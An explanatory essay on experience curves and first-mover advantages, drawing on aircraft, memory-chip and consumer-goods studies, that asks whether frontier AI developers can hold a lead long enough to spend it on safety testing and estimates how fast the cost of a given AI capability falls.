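# Experience curves and first-mover advantages in frontier AI, and the time they leave for safety work

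## What are experience curves and first-mover advantages, and why apply them to AI developers?

An experience curve describes how the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units a firm has made doubles. Engineers and economists also call this Wright's law. A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit in cost, resources or customers that a firm gains by entering a market or innovating before its rivals. In the 1960s, business strategists combined the two ideas and advised firms to start early and grow fast, because the firm with the most experience would have the lowest costs and could stay ahead.

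Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. If the strategists' model fits these companies, an early leader might hold its position for years, which would matter for safety. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities and fixing the problems found take staff and computing power, and often delay the release. A developer with a secure lead can do this work more easily than one that expects a rival to pass it within weeks.

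### Wright's airplanes and Henderson's advice

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, published graphs that set the cost of each airplane against its place in the production sequence. He had few airplanes to work with. As Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime aircraft production, one of Wright's series stopped short of 150 airplanes and another short of 40. On logarithmic axes the graphs looked like straight lines, which means that cost follows a power law:

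c(x) = c1·x^(-b)

Here c1 is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the unit cost by 2^(-b), so it always saves the same percentage, 1 - 2^(-b). This percentage is called the learning rate (unrelated to the machine learning setting of the same name). At a learning rate of 20 percent, the figure that most accounts credit to Wright, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Savings then slow because each further 20 percent cut requires doubling total output again, and the cost does not reach 10 until roughly the 1,300th unit.

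Boeing's B-17 bomber shows how large the effect can be. The first five production aircraft, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Mishina fitted the formula to these data and got a b of 0.472, or a fall of 27.9 percent per doubling. The price the government paid fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up most of an airplane's cost and partly because the later aircraft were better.

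The learning curve that managers knew after the war covered only labor. Bruce Henderson, who founded the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 1963, extended it to all of a firm's costs. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, Henderson traced the idea to a client in a process industry, such as chemicals, that had cut its costs for years but remained a marginal competitor because its larger rivals were further down the same curve. Semiconductor prices then seemed to fall steadily by about 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, and in 1966 BCG named the pattern the experience curve. In a later retrospective, BCG gave the theory's typical range as 20 to 30 percent after inflation.

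Henderson advised firms to seek market share early, even if that meant low prices at first, and this advice follows from the formula. When two firms are on the same curve, their relative cost depends only on the ratio of their cumulative outputs. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a firm with twice its rival's experience makes each unit for 20 percent less. It can set a price at which it earns a profit and the rival does not, win more customers, and gain experience faster still.

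The cost advantage from a head start shrinks over time if annual output stays constant. Suppose two firms make the same number of units every year, but one began two years earlier. After its fourth year, the leader has made twice as many units as its rival, and its costs are 20 percent lower. After its tenth year, it has made only 25 percent more, and its costs are 7 percent lower. The advantage can last, however, if output grows exponentially. If each firm's cumulative output doubles every year, a firm that started one year earlier always has twice the experience, and its costs stay 20 percent lower. AI developers have expanded very fast, which is one reason to take the model seriously for them.

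Henderson believed that the effect appeared in every business, though he admitted that nobody had adequately explained it. In an early objection, *Cumulated Output and Cost Behaviour*, Lofthouse (1974) called the case for maximizing market share doubtful and noted that its supporters attributed the falling costs to a mixture of economies of scale, technological progress and learning by doing.

### Practice, size and the passage of time

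A latecomer's prospects depend on why costs fall. Economies of scale come from the rate of output. A plant that makes a thousand units a month may make each one more cheaply than a plant that makes ten, even on the day it opens. The learning curve, as Langlois (1999) explains in *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge*, relates cost to everything the firm has made so far. Costs can also fall over time because suppliers improve or science advances, even if the firm makes nothing.

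A latecomer with enough capital can buy scale, and it benefits automatically from improvements that come with time, so only experience that stays inside the first firm protects its lead.

These causes are hard to tell apart. In a growing business, the rate of output and cumulative output both rise over time while cost falls, so researchers can fit the fall in cost to the rate, the cumulative output or the passage of time. Wright's own explanation included both workers' growing proficiency and the spreading of set-up time over more airplanes, which is an economy of scale. Mishina points out that Wright's reasons match, almost one for one, those that Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of an ordinary pin factory with ten workers.

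The end of the B-17 program offers a glimpse of the difference. Boeing cut monthly production from a peak of 362 aircraft in March 1944 to 100 in December, and labor per aircraft rose again, from 15,316 hours in August to 21,357. Cumulative output was still growing, so on a pure experience curve the hours should have kept falling. (The plant was also switching to another bomber, the B-29, so the lower rate of output may not be the whole explanation.)

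Falling costs can also raise output, because cheaper products sell more. Wartime production helps separate this effect from experience, since military need set the quantities. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used data from the Second World War and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time. If the same split held for AI, a follower would get about half of the leader's improvement just by waiting.

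### What a first mover can gain

Lower cost through experience is only one of the advantages an early start can bring. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research on pioneering firms and traced their advantages to three sources.

- **Technological leadership.** A firm gets ahead by moving down the experience curve or by winning a race for a patent or a research result.
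- **Pre-emption of scarce assets.** A firm secures something limited, such as a raw material or a good location, before its rivals can. For an AI developer the likely candidates are advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers.
- **Buyers' switching costs.** Customers who change supplier must retrain staff, rewrite software or break a contract, so a newcomer has to offer them more than an equally good product.

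They later added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

The same review also listed advantages of entering later. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A major change in technology can give them an opportunity to enter, and an established leader may be slow to adapt to it. Lieberman (2010), in *First mover advantage*, writes that technological leadership is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. He adds that pre-emption seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Few industries have moved faster than AI, so the warning about leapfrogging is especially relevant to AI developers.

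Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, recommend suspicion whenever someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism. They also point out that a pioneer may do well because of the same skills that allowed it to be first. An AI developer may keep producing the best model because it has the best researchers, in which case its early start explains little. Lieberman has become more pessimistic over time, and told UCLA Anderson Review for *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well."

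### How developers make and pay for a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers start with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training requires.

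Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it a dependable assistant, so developers continue training it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming, and a person, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Alongside these large runs, developers train many smaller models to find out which data, designs and settings work, and many of the ideas fail. Once a model is ready, the developer serves it to users, and each answer takes more computation. Developers buy chips or rent them from cloud companies, and they also pay for data, electricity and salaries. Subscriptions and usage fees cover part of these costs, and investors or a parent company cover the rest.

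Experience is harder to measure for an AI developer than for an aircraft factory, where Wright could count airplanes. An AI developer's "cumulative output" might mean models trained, experiments run, computation used or answers served, and the developer may not learn the same things from each. For example, serving a billion answers may teach it how to serve a model more cheaply but not how to train a better one.

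In AI too, the effects of scale are easy to mistake for those of experience. If a model costs $500 million to train, the training cost per subscriber is $50 for a developer with 10 million subscribers and $5 for one with 100 million, even if the larger developer has learned nothing from experience.

The product also keeps changing. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 before mass production began, whereas AI developers replace their best models with different ones, often within months. The closest equivalent to "the same product" is the same level of capability, so we need a way to measure capability before we can ask what a given level costs or who reached it first.

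The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is such a measure. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, is useful only for a while: weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitched about 40 benchmarks together to compare around 200 models. Their method gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. Leaving guesswork aside, the expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between model and benchmark:

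score = 1 / (1 + e^(-s(C - D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores. We can then compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

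The index can express a lead in months, as the time between one developer's model reaching a given score and a rival's model reaching it. But a single score doesn't show specialized strengths, and developers can tune their models to score well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this tuning is more aggressive for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so these models may be further behind than their scores suggest. A model that a developer keeps to itself, with no published results, gets no score.

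### The argument under test

Applied to AI, the strategists' model becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Experience lowers a frontier developer's costs.
2. Lower costs produce a lead in capability.
3. The lead persists.
4. The developer can spend the lead on safety.

Each step can fail on its own. If one does, this route to safety work fails too, but others remain. A lead might come from scarce chips or loyal customers instead, or rivals might agree to slow down together.

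Costs may fall mainly because chips improve and researchers publish their methods, in which case a newcomer benefits as much as an established developer. Even if experience makes a developer more efficient, a richer rival can outspend it. A developer that needs 20 percent less money for the same result gets 25 percent more from a given budget, but a competitor with a 50 percent larger budget still gets more.

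A firm can lose its lead through spillover, the share of its learning that lowers its rivals' costs. Spillover happens when employees change jobs and when competitors study published papers and released models. A new training method can also make much of the firm's old experience worthless.

The last step depends on the safety margin, which is how long a developer can delay, or how much compute it can divert, for testing and safety work before a rival overtakes it. A three-month lead is too short for six months of testing. Even a developer that has enough time may prefer to use it to train the next, more capable model.

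## When has an experience curve protected the leader in other industries?

In the 1980s economists turned the strategists' advice into formal theory, and later researchers tested it on memory chips, aircraft and consumer goods. In theory, an experience curve can protect a leader almost completely if what the leader learns stays inside the firm. In practice, leaders have rarely had that much protection, because rivals picked up a good part of what they knew and a new generation of the product often made the rest worthless.

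### Selling below cost to gain experience

Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modeled competition between firms whose unit costs fall as they gain experience. Each unit a firm makes today slightly lowers the cost of every later unit, so the true cost of today's unit is less than what the firm spends to make it.

Suppose the first unit costs 100, the learning rate is 20 percent and the firm will make 1,000 units over the product's life. If we ignore interest, the firm's total cost depends only on how many units it makes, so an extra unit at the start adds only the cost of the 1,001st, about 11. At a steady price of 20, the firm loses money on roughly the first 150 units, but over the whole run it takes in 20,000 and spends about 15,900.

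At this point, the established firm can cut its price to 12 and still make a profit, while a newcomer's first unit costs 100 to make. If the price were 12, the newcomer would lose money on each of its first 725 units, for a total loss of about 4,000. Economists call this an entry barrier.

The barrier depends on the established firm keeping what it learns secret. If the newcomer could learn as much from the established firm's output as from its own, its first unit would cost about 11. Even if it learned only a third as much from the established firm's output as from its own, its first unit would cost about 15. *Learning Curve Spillovers and Market Performance* (Ghemawat and Spence, 1985) analyzed this case of shared learning, in which the barriers largely disappear.

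*The learning curve, diffusion, and competitive strategy* (Lieberman, 1987) compares secret and shared learning in a game-theoretic model, in which each firm takes its rivals' responses into account. When learning stays inside each firm, the best policy is to start below cost and hold the price roughly constant as cost falls. When learning spreads, competitors get part of the benefit of every extra unit a firm makes, so the firm has less reason to sell at a loss. It sets its price closer to current cost, and the two fall roughly in parallel. Most studies of long-run prices have observed this parallel fall. The steady decline in chip prices that BCG noticed in the 1960s may therefore have been a sign that chip makers were learning from each other.

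Henderson expected the race down the experience curve to pay off for the winner. In Lieberman's model, the race usually lowers industry profits because every firm cuts its price to try to get ahead. The exception is the rare case in which one firm can pre-empt the market. Firms in the model earn more if learning spreads between them, or if none of them plans ahead. For AI developers, lower profits would mean less money for safety work, even at the leading firm.

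### How much a leak narrows the gap

Suppose a leader has made 200 units and a follower 100, again with a learning rate of 20 percent. Each firm's effective experience is its own output plus some fraction s of its rival's:

effective experience = own output + s × rival's output

If s is 0, the firms learn nothing from each other. The leader has twice the follower's experience, so its unit cost is 20 percent lower. If s is one third, the leader has 200 + 33 = 233 units of effective experience and the follower has 100 + 67 = 167. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, and the cost gap shrinks to about 10 percent. If s is 1, both firms have 300 units and there is no cost gap.

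So a leak of one third removes about half of the leader's advantage when there is a single follower. It removes much more in a crowded industry, because all firms learn from the same large pool of other firms' output. With 17 followers that have each made 100 units, the leader has about 767 units of effective experience and each follower has 700, so the leader's costs are only 3 percent lower.

Patents do not necessarily stop such leaks. Lieberman and Montgomery cite early studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs. Rivals copied 60 percent of them within four years. Production methods tend to leak more slowly than the products themselves.

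### Seven generations of memory chips

The best measurement of such leaks comes from makers of DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the chips used as a computer's working memory. Early in a chip's life as much as 90 percent of output may be defective, and with experience a producer can bring that below 10 percent. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japanese firms, with government help, would use their experience with one generation of chips to dominate all later ones.

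Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested such claims with quarterly data on prices and each firm's shipments from 1974 to 1992. The data covered 32 producers and seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. On average, 18 firms made each generation.

They had no figures for each firm's costs, so they inferred them from market shares. In a standard model of competition (Cournot's, in which firms choose how much to produce), a firm's marginal cost follows from the market price, its market share and the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly buyers react to price:

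marginal cost = price × (1 - market share / elasticity)

Irwin and Klenow took the elasticity to be 1.8. A firm with 36 percent of the market would then have costs 20 percent below the price, and one with 9 percent would have costs 5 percent below it. (Cost here is net of the future savings from making the unit.) They then asked what kind of experience best explained these inferred costs: the firm's own output, that of other firms in its country, or output abroad.

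The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 14 to 29 percent across the chips. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as it did when a rival made one. Firms learned about as much from production abroad as from other firms in their own country. A unit made by another domestic firm taught a firm 0.28 times as much as a unit of its own, and a unit made abroad taught it 0.32 times as much. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, and the data did not support the popular idea that they learned from American firms while American firms learned nothing from them.

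A firm thus kept most of the benefit from each extra chip it made. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a typical firm's total experience came from its rivals.

One weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the assumed model of competition. With an elasticity of 1.4 the spillovers are about 0.2, and with an elasticity of 2.2 they are nearly 0.4. Here, as elsewhere, experience is also hard to separate from the passage of time. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely moved, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18 percent to about 1 percent. They also could not tell how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or swapped information, and firms may have learned from partners in joint ventures, though the data did not clearly show that partners learned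 more from each other than other firms did.

### When the product changes

Irwin and Klenow's most relevant finding for AI is that experience with one generation of chip meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases, the moves from the 4-kilobit to the 16-kilobit chip and from the 256-kilobit to the 1-megabit chip. They found no carry-over for the two latest generations.

The list of producers fits this result. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered successfully with the 64-kilobit chip, while five experienced firms left. Four more firms entered and three left in the next generation. Only four of the 32 firms made all seven generations.

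A leader's cost advantage in a new product depends on how much experience carries over from the old one. Suppose a leader has made 200 units of an old product and a follower has made 100, and each then makes 50 units of its replacement. The leader's costs are about 15 percent lower than the follower's if experience with the old product counts in full and none leaks to the other firm, 5 percent lower if a tenth of it counts, and the same if none counts.

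A DRAM generation lasted three to five years, so a leader had some time to profit from its experience before starting again. AI models last only months. If little experience carried over from one model to the next, a developer would barely move down the curve before having to start again, and a follower could catch up by skipping a generation.

Experience may carry over from one generation to the next more in AI than in chipmaking. Irwin and Klenow measured what firms learned by manufacturing chips, not their skill in research and development. Much of that manufacturing knowledge consisted of small adjustments to the production of one design. An AI developer's knowledge of how to run experiments, or how to keep a very large training run from failing, could be useful for many successive models.

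### Experience that fades

A firm can also lose experience without any change in the product. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* examined the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Labor per plane at first followed a classic learning curve, falling to about a sixth of its starting level by the 112th plane. It then rose again, peaking at the 181st.

Demand for the L-1011 was erratic, and yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed lost skills whenever it laid off workers, and often couldn't hire the same people back when orders recovered. Union rules made the loss worse by letting senior employees claim other people's jobs, and a single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves. A strike, changes in the rate of output and the introduction of a new model explained the pattern less well.

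Benkard modeled experience as a stock that shrinks by a fixed percentage every month. The best fit was:

experience this month = 0.96 × last month's experience + last month's output

At this rate, only 61 percent of a firm's experience remains after a year. This limits any head start, because a firm with steady output can never hold more than 25 months' worth of production as experience, however long it has been in business. A follower with the same monthly output reaches 77 percent of that limit in three years and 91 percent in five. The exact rate probably applies only to Lockheed, since aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely and the union rules were unusual.

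Even knowledge of a closely related product was only partly useful. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978 and built it in the same plants. Benkard estimated that the two versions shared about 70 percent of their production tasks.

Lockheed kept the L-1011's price low, as the theory recommends for a firm that is still learning. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard 2004) found that the plane sold for less than its current variable cost during essentially its whole 14-year run. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on these sales, on top of about $2.5 billion in development costs, and then gave up the plane. In Benkard's model of the industry, this was a reasonable gamble because Lockheed always had a fair chance of future success. But the L-1011 was competing with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and low prices did not win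 Lockheed a secure position.

Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2007) found in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* that forgetting can help the leader, even though a leader has more to forget. In their basic model two firms compete for one buyer at a time. The firm that makes the sale gains a unit of know-how, and each firm may lose a unit through forgetting. Besanko and colleagues compare this to "racing down an upward moving escalator."

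If forgetting is weak, one firm may get ahead, but eventually both reach the bottom of the curve. If forgetting is very strong, neither firm invests in experience. In between, one firm can come to dominate the market permanently. Every sale it wins renews its own know-how and leaves its rival's to decay, so it has a strong reason to keep cutting prices. For some settings of the model, the firms may either share the market or fight until one dominates, depending on what they expect. The model has no spillovers, so it probably overstates how easily a firm could dominate an industry like memory chips.

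For safety work, this kind of dominance has an awkward side. The leader stays ahead because it never lets up. If it paused, its own know-how would fade while its rival practiced. A lead that rests on experience may therefore be one that its owner cannot afford to spend. (An AI developer that delays a release for testing can continue its experiments in the meantime, so it would lose less than an aircraft maker that stops its production line.)

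### The missing pioneers

Beyond the research on how costs behave in chips and aircraft, other studies examine more broadly whether firms that enter a market first do better. In the 1980s, it seemed that they did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* gives typical figures from PIMS, a large database of businesses: pioneers had average market shares of about 30 percent, early followers 19 percent and late entrants 13 percent.

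These figures suffered from survivor bias because researchers built the PIMS database by surveying firms that were still in business. A pioneer that had failed could not answer, so its market share of zero never entered the average, and a surviving competitor could call itself the pioneer. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, note that 52 percent of the businesses in PIMS described themselves as pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category.

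Golder and Tellis looked for the real pioneer in each product category, the first firm to sell in it, by reading magazines and books written while the market was young. In personal computers that was MITS, which entered in 1975, before Apple. In disposable diapers it was Chux, which entered 11 years before Pampers.

For 36 categories, they could compare these pioneers with the "early leaders," the firms with the largest market share when each category began to grow quickly.

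| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

In these data, pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent. Counting failed pioneers as zero lowers the average to 10 percent, which shows the effect of survivor bias. Golder and Tellis attribute the remaining gap, between 19 percent and the older figure of 30 percent, mainly to firms that the surveys had wrongly labeled as pioneers.

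In product categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. The failure rate was 67 percent for pioneers of durable goods, such as appliances and electronics, and 28 percent for pioneers of nondurable goods, such as food and detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables.

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Golder and Tellis chose them because they were already succeeding, and left out all the followers that entered at the same time and failed, so the comparison can't show that waiting helps. The study does show that being first doesn't guarantee survival.

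The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis counted 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that the relevant market is plain-paper copiers, which Xerox pioneered. Golder and Tellis had argued for broad categories because every leader is a pioneer if the category is narrow enough. AI would be especially open to such disputes, because almost every new type of model could count as a new market.

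VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, examined whether researchers' methods affected how often they found an advantage. Researchers were much more likely to find one when they measured success by market share rather than profit or survival, when they picked out individual industries to study, or when they ignored how strong the competing firms were. VanderWerf and Mahon concluded that a test with none of these questionable practices would find a first-mover advantage no more often than chance would.

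VanderWerf and Mahon, however, found little evidence that survivor bias affected the results. Their finding and Golder and Tellis's can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Golder and Tellis showed that leaving out failures inflates pioneers' average market share. VanderWerf and Mahon asked whether a test would find pioneers ahead of followers, and a survey of survivors leaves out failed followers as well as failed pioneers. Survivor bias can therefore exaggerate how well pioneers do without always changing how they compare with followers.

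Lieberman and Montgomery report a study by Boulding and Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A decade of higher profits would leave an AI developer plenty of room for safety work. But the study used PIMS data, so it omits the same pioneers, and probably few of the businesses in it replaced their products as often as AI developers do.

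### Where a lead lasted

Golder and Tellis examined 50 categories and found only four in which the pioneer was still the leader. Experience does not clearly explain any of the four. Bell secured the telephone market after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, and paid Western Union 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years. Coca-Cola's original recipe contained cocaine as well as caffeine, which probably helped bring customers back. RCA still sold the most color televisions, but its owner found the business too unprofitable to keep. Golder and Tellis saw only Crisco shortening as a clear case of a pioneer that had stayed ahead because it was first.

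In models by Suarez and Lanzolla, described in UCLA Anderson Review, pioneers did best in markets that evolved slowly and saw no major technological advances. A later study of European mobile phone companies supported this. The pioneers of second-generation networks had higher market shares and profits than their rivals, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

A firm can even make itself more vulnerable to change by following the curve too closely. AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve* summarizes an article by Abernathy and Wayne about how Ford did this in the years of the Model T. Ford became so specialized in making one car cheaply that its product innovation declined. Abernathy and Wayne argued that the conditions that encourage innovation differ from those that suit established high-volume production, and that a firm may struggle to switch between them.

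Some leaders have nevertheless lasted through repeated changes of product. Gillette, which was not the first to sell safety razors, stayed in front by constantly introducing new ones, even when they took sales from its older brands. Samsung did something similar in memory chips, an industry where production experience rarely carried over. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung first needed a great deal of outside money to build its technical skills, and was then able to enter first in several successive generations. At the start of each, it had most of the market and little price competition, and it reinvested the high profits in developing the next.

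Experience alone is most likely to protect a leader if its methods stay secret, its rivals are few and it makes much the same product for years without long interruptions. In fast-changing industries, a lead has lasted when the firm could pay for each new generation of products with the profits from the one before. That can work even if manufacturing experience becomes worthless with each generation, but it requires a period of high profits after each launch, which a follower that catches up within months would cut short.

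## How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall?

A frontier developer can charge most for a model before a rival matches it. How long that takes depends partly on how much cheaper the same capability has become in the meantime. Three costs are easy to confuse here:

- The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls fast. Estimates of the yearly improvement run from about 3-fold to 60-fold.
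- The cost of training the newest frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year.
- The price of answering queries at a fixed quality falls about 5- to 10-fold a year, but much faster for some tasks than for others.

The first matters most to a follower because it determines the catch-up cost, which is what the follower pays to reach a capability that a leader already has. It is also the hardest to measure, so we begin with the other two.

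### The newest model costs more every year

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Each year since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance than the year before. Dividing 5 by 1.49 suggests that training costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. At the reported rate, a developer that spends $100 million training a model this year will spend $350 million on next year's and about $1.2 billion on the one after.

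An earlier study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth. It covered up to 45 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It estimated that the cost of the final training run, counting energy and the share of the hardware's useful life it used up, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At cloud rental rates, the same runs cost about twice as much, and the growth was 2.6-fold a year. The newer figure of 3.5 may reflect a real acceleration, or only a different choice of models and years.

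For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the total, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Better algorithms reduce hardware and energy costs, but a follower still has to pay its researchers.

Training bills can rise while the cost of a given capability falls, because developers usually use the savings to train a more capable model rather than to make the same one for less.

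### Answering a query gets cheaper, but unevenly

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and historical prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models on such tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned longer before answering.

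Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of a given AI capability, but its price can also fall because competition cuts sellers' margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which controls for changes in competition, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result for one test of graduate-level science questions as 3.22-fold (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75) and puts the hardware gain at about 1.3-fold.

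These two gains multiply to roughly 4-fold a year. If they apply to closed models too, they leave a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4 of the 5- to 10-fold fall in price unexplained. Shrinking margins are a likely explanation. If so, that part of the fall reduces the profits a leader hopes to spend on its next model.

How fast prices fall also depends on the task. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

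cost of a correct answer = cost of one attempt / probability of success

Erol and colleagues measured the cost per correct answer, so a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 50 cents. If a human expert would be cheaper, they used the expert's fee. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost for complex math problems halved every few months.

On AIME, a hard math contest for high school students, a correct answer cost $14.01 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.03 with its later reasoning model o3-mini. On graduate-level science questions, the same switch cut the cost only from $14.07 to $8.18. On two-digit addition, o3-mini cost over 20 times as much as a small model Meta had already released. So a developer with a new method may gain a large cost advantage in one market and none in another.

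### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by tracking how much compute later programs needed to match the score of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), developers could match it with 97.7 percent less compute by 2019, a 43-fold improvement in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Later work on image classification found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year.

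For language models, several well-known estimates put the yearly improvement at around 3- or 4-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three of them: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a 2025 guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 3-fold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure is for pretraining compute and the one from Gundlach and colleagues is for the price of running finished models, and one could change without the other.

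Estimates that cover only pretraining also miss what developers gain from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports in detail on data about this that Anthropic published in December 2026. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

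All these rates are per year, not per doubling of output, so they show how fast costs fall but not whether experience is the cause.

### A sixfold gain each year

Ho and colleagues used their combined capability score to estimate efficiency for whole models, including the effects of reinforcement learning. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k·log(F) + b

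Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Frontier developers usually increase compute and improve their algorithms and data at the same time, so we cannot tell from their models alone how much each contributed.

Ho and colleagues therefore began with families of models whose developer had used the same methods and data throughout and varied the amount of compute. They had enough data for three, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model with known compute, and found that among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. (These numbers are on the study's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, not on that of the later index.)

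A developer still using last year's methods would have to make up the 0.297 with compute alone. That would mean raising log(F) by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which multiplies compute by e^1.77, or about 6. A developer using this year's methods therefore needs about a sixth of the compute that the same capability required last year.

This central figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The estimated yearly gain is 4-fold using only the LLaMA 2 family, 5-fold using only LLaMA and 20-fold using only LLaMA 3.1. The full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold. They also had to assume, without being able to test it, that a better method saves the same percentage of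 compute in small and large training runs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review of such estimates, concludes that almost all the evidence points to fast progress, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better data rather than better algorithms.

We can also use the formula to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, it contributed 0.168 × log(5), or 0.27 units, and better algorithms contributed about 0.30, so each accounted for roughly half of the progress.

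### Catching up may be cheaper still

A follower only has to match a capability that already exists, and it can learn from the leader's model, for example by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know what a model's own training compute could achieve. It makes more sense to include distilled models when estimating a follower's costs.

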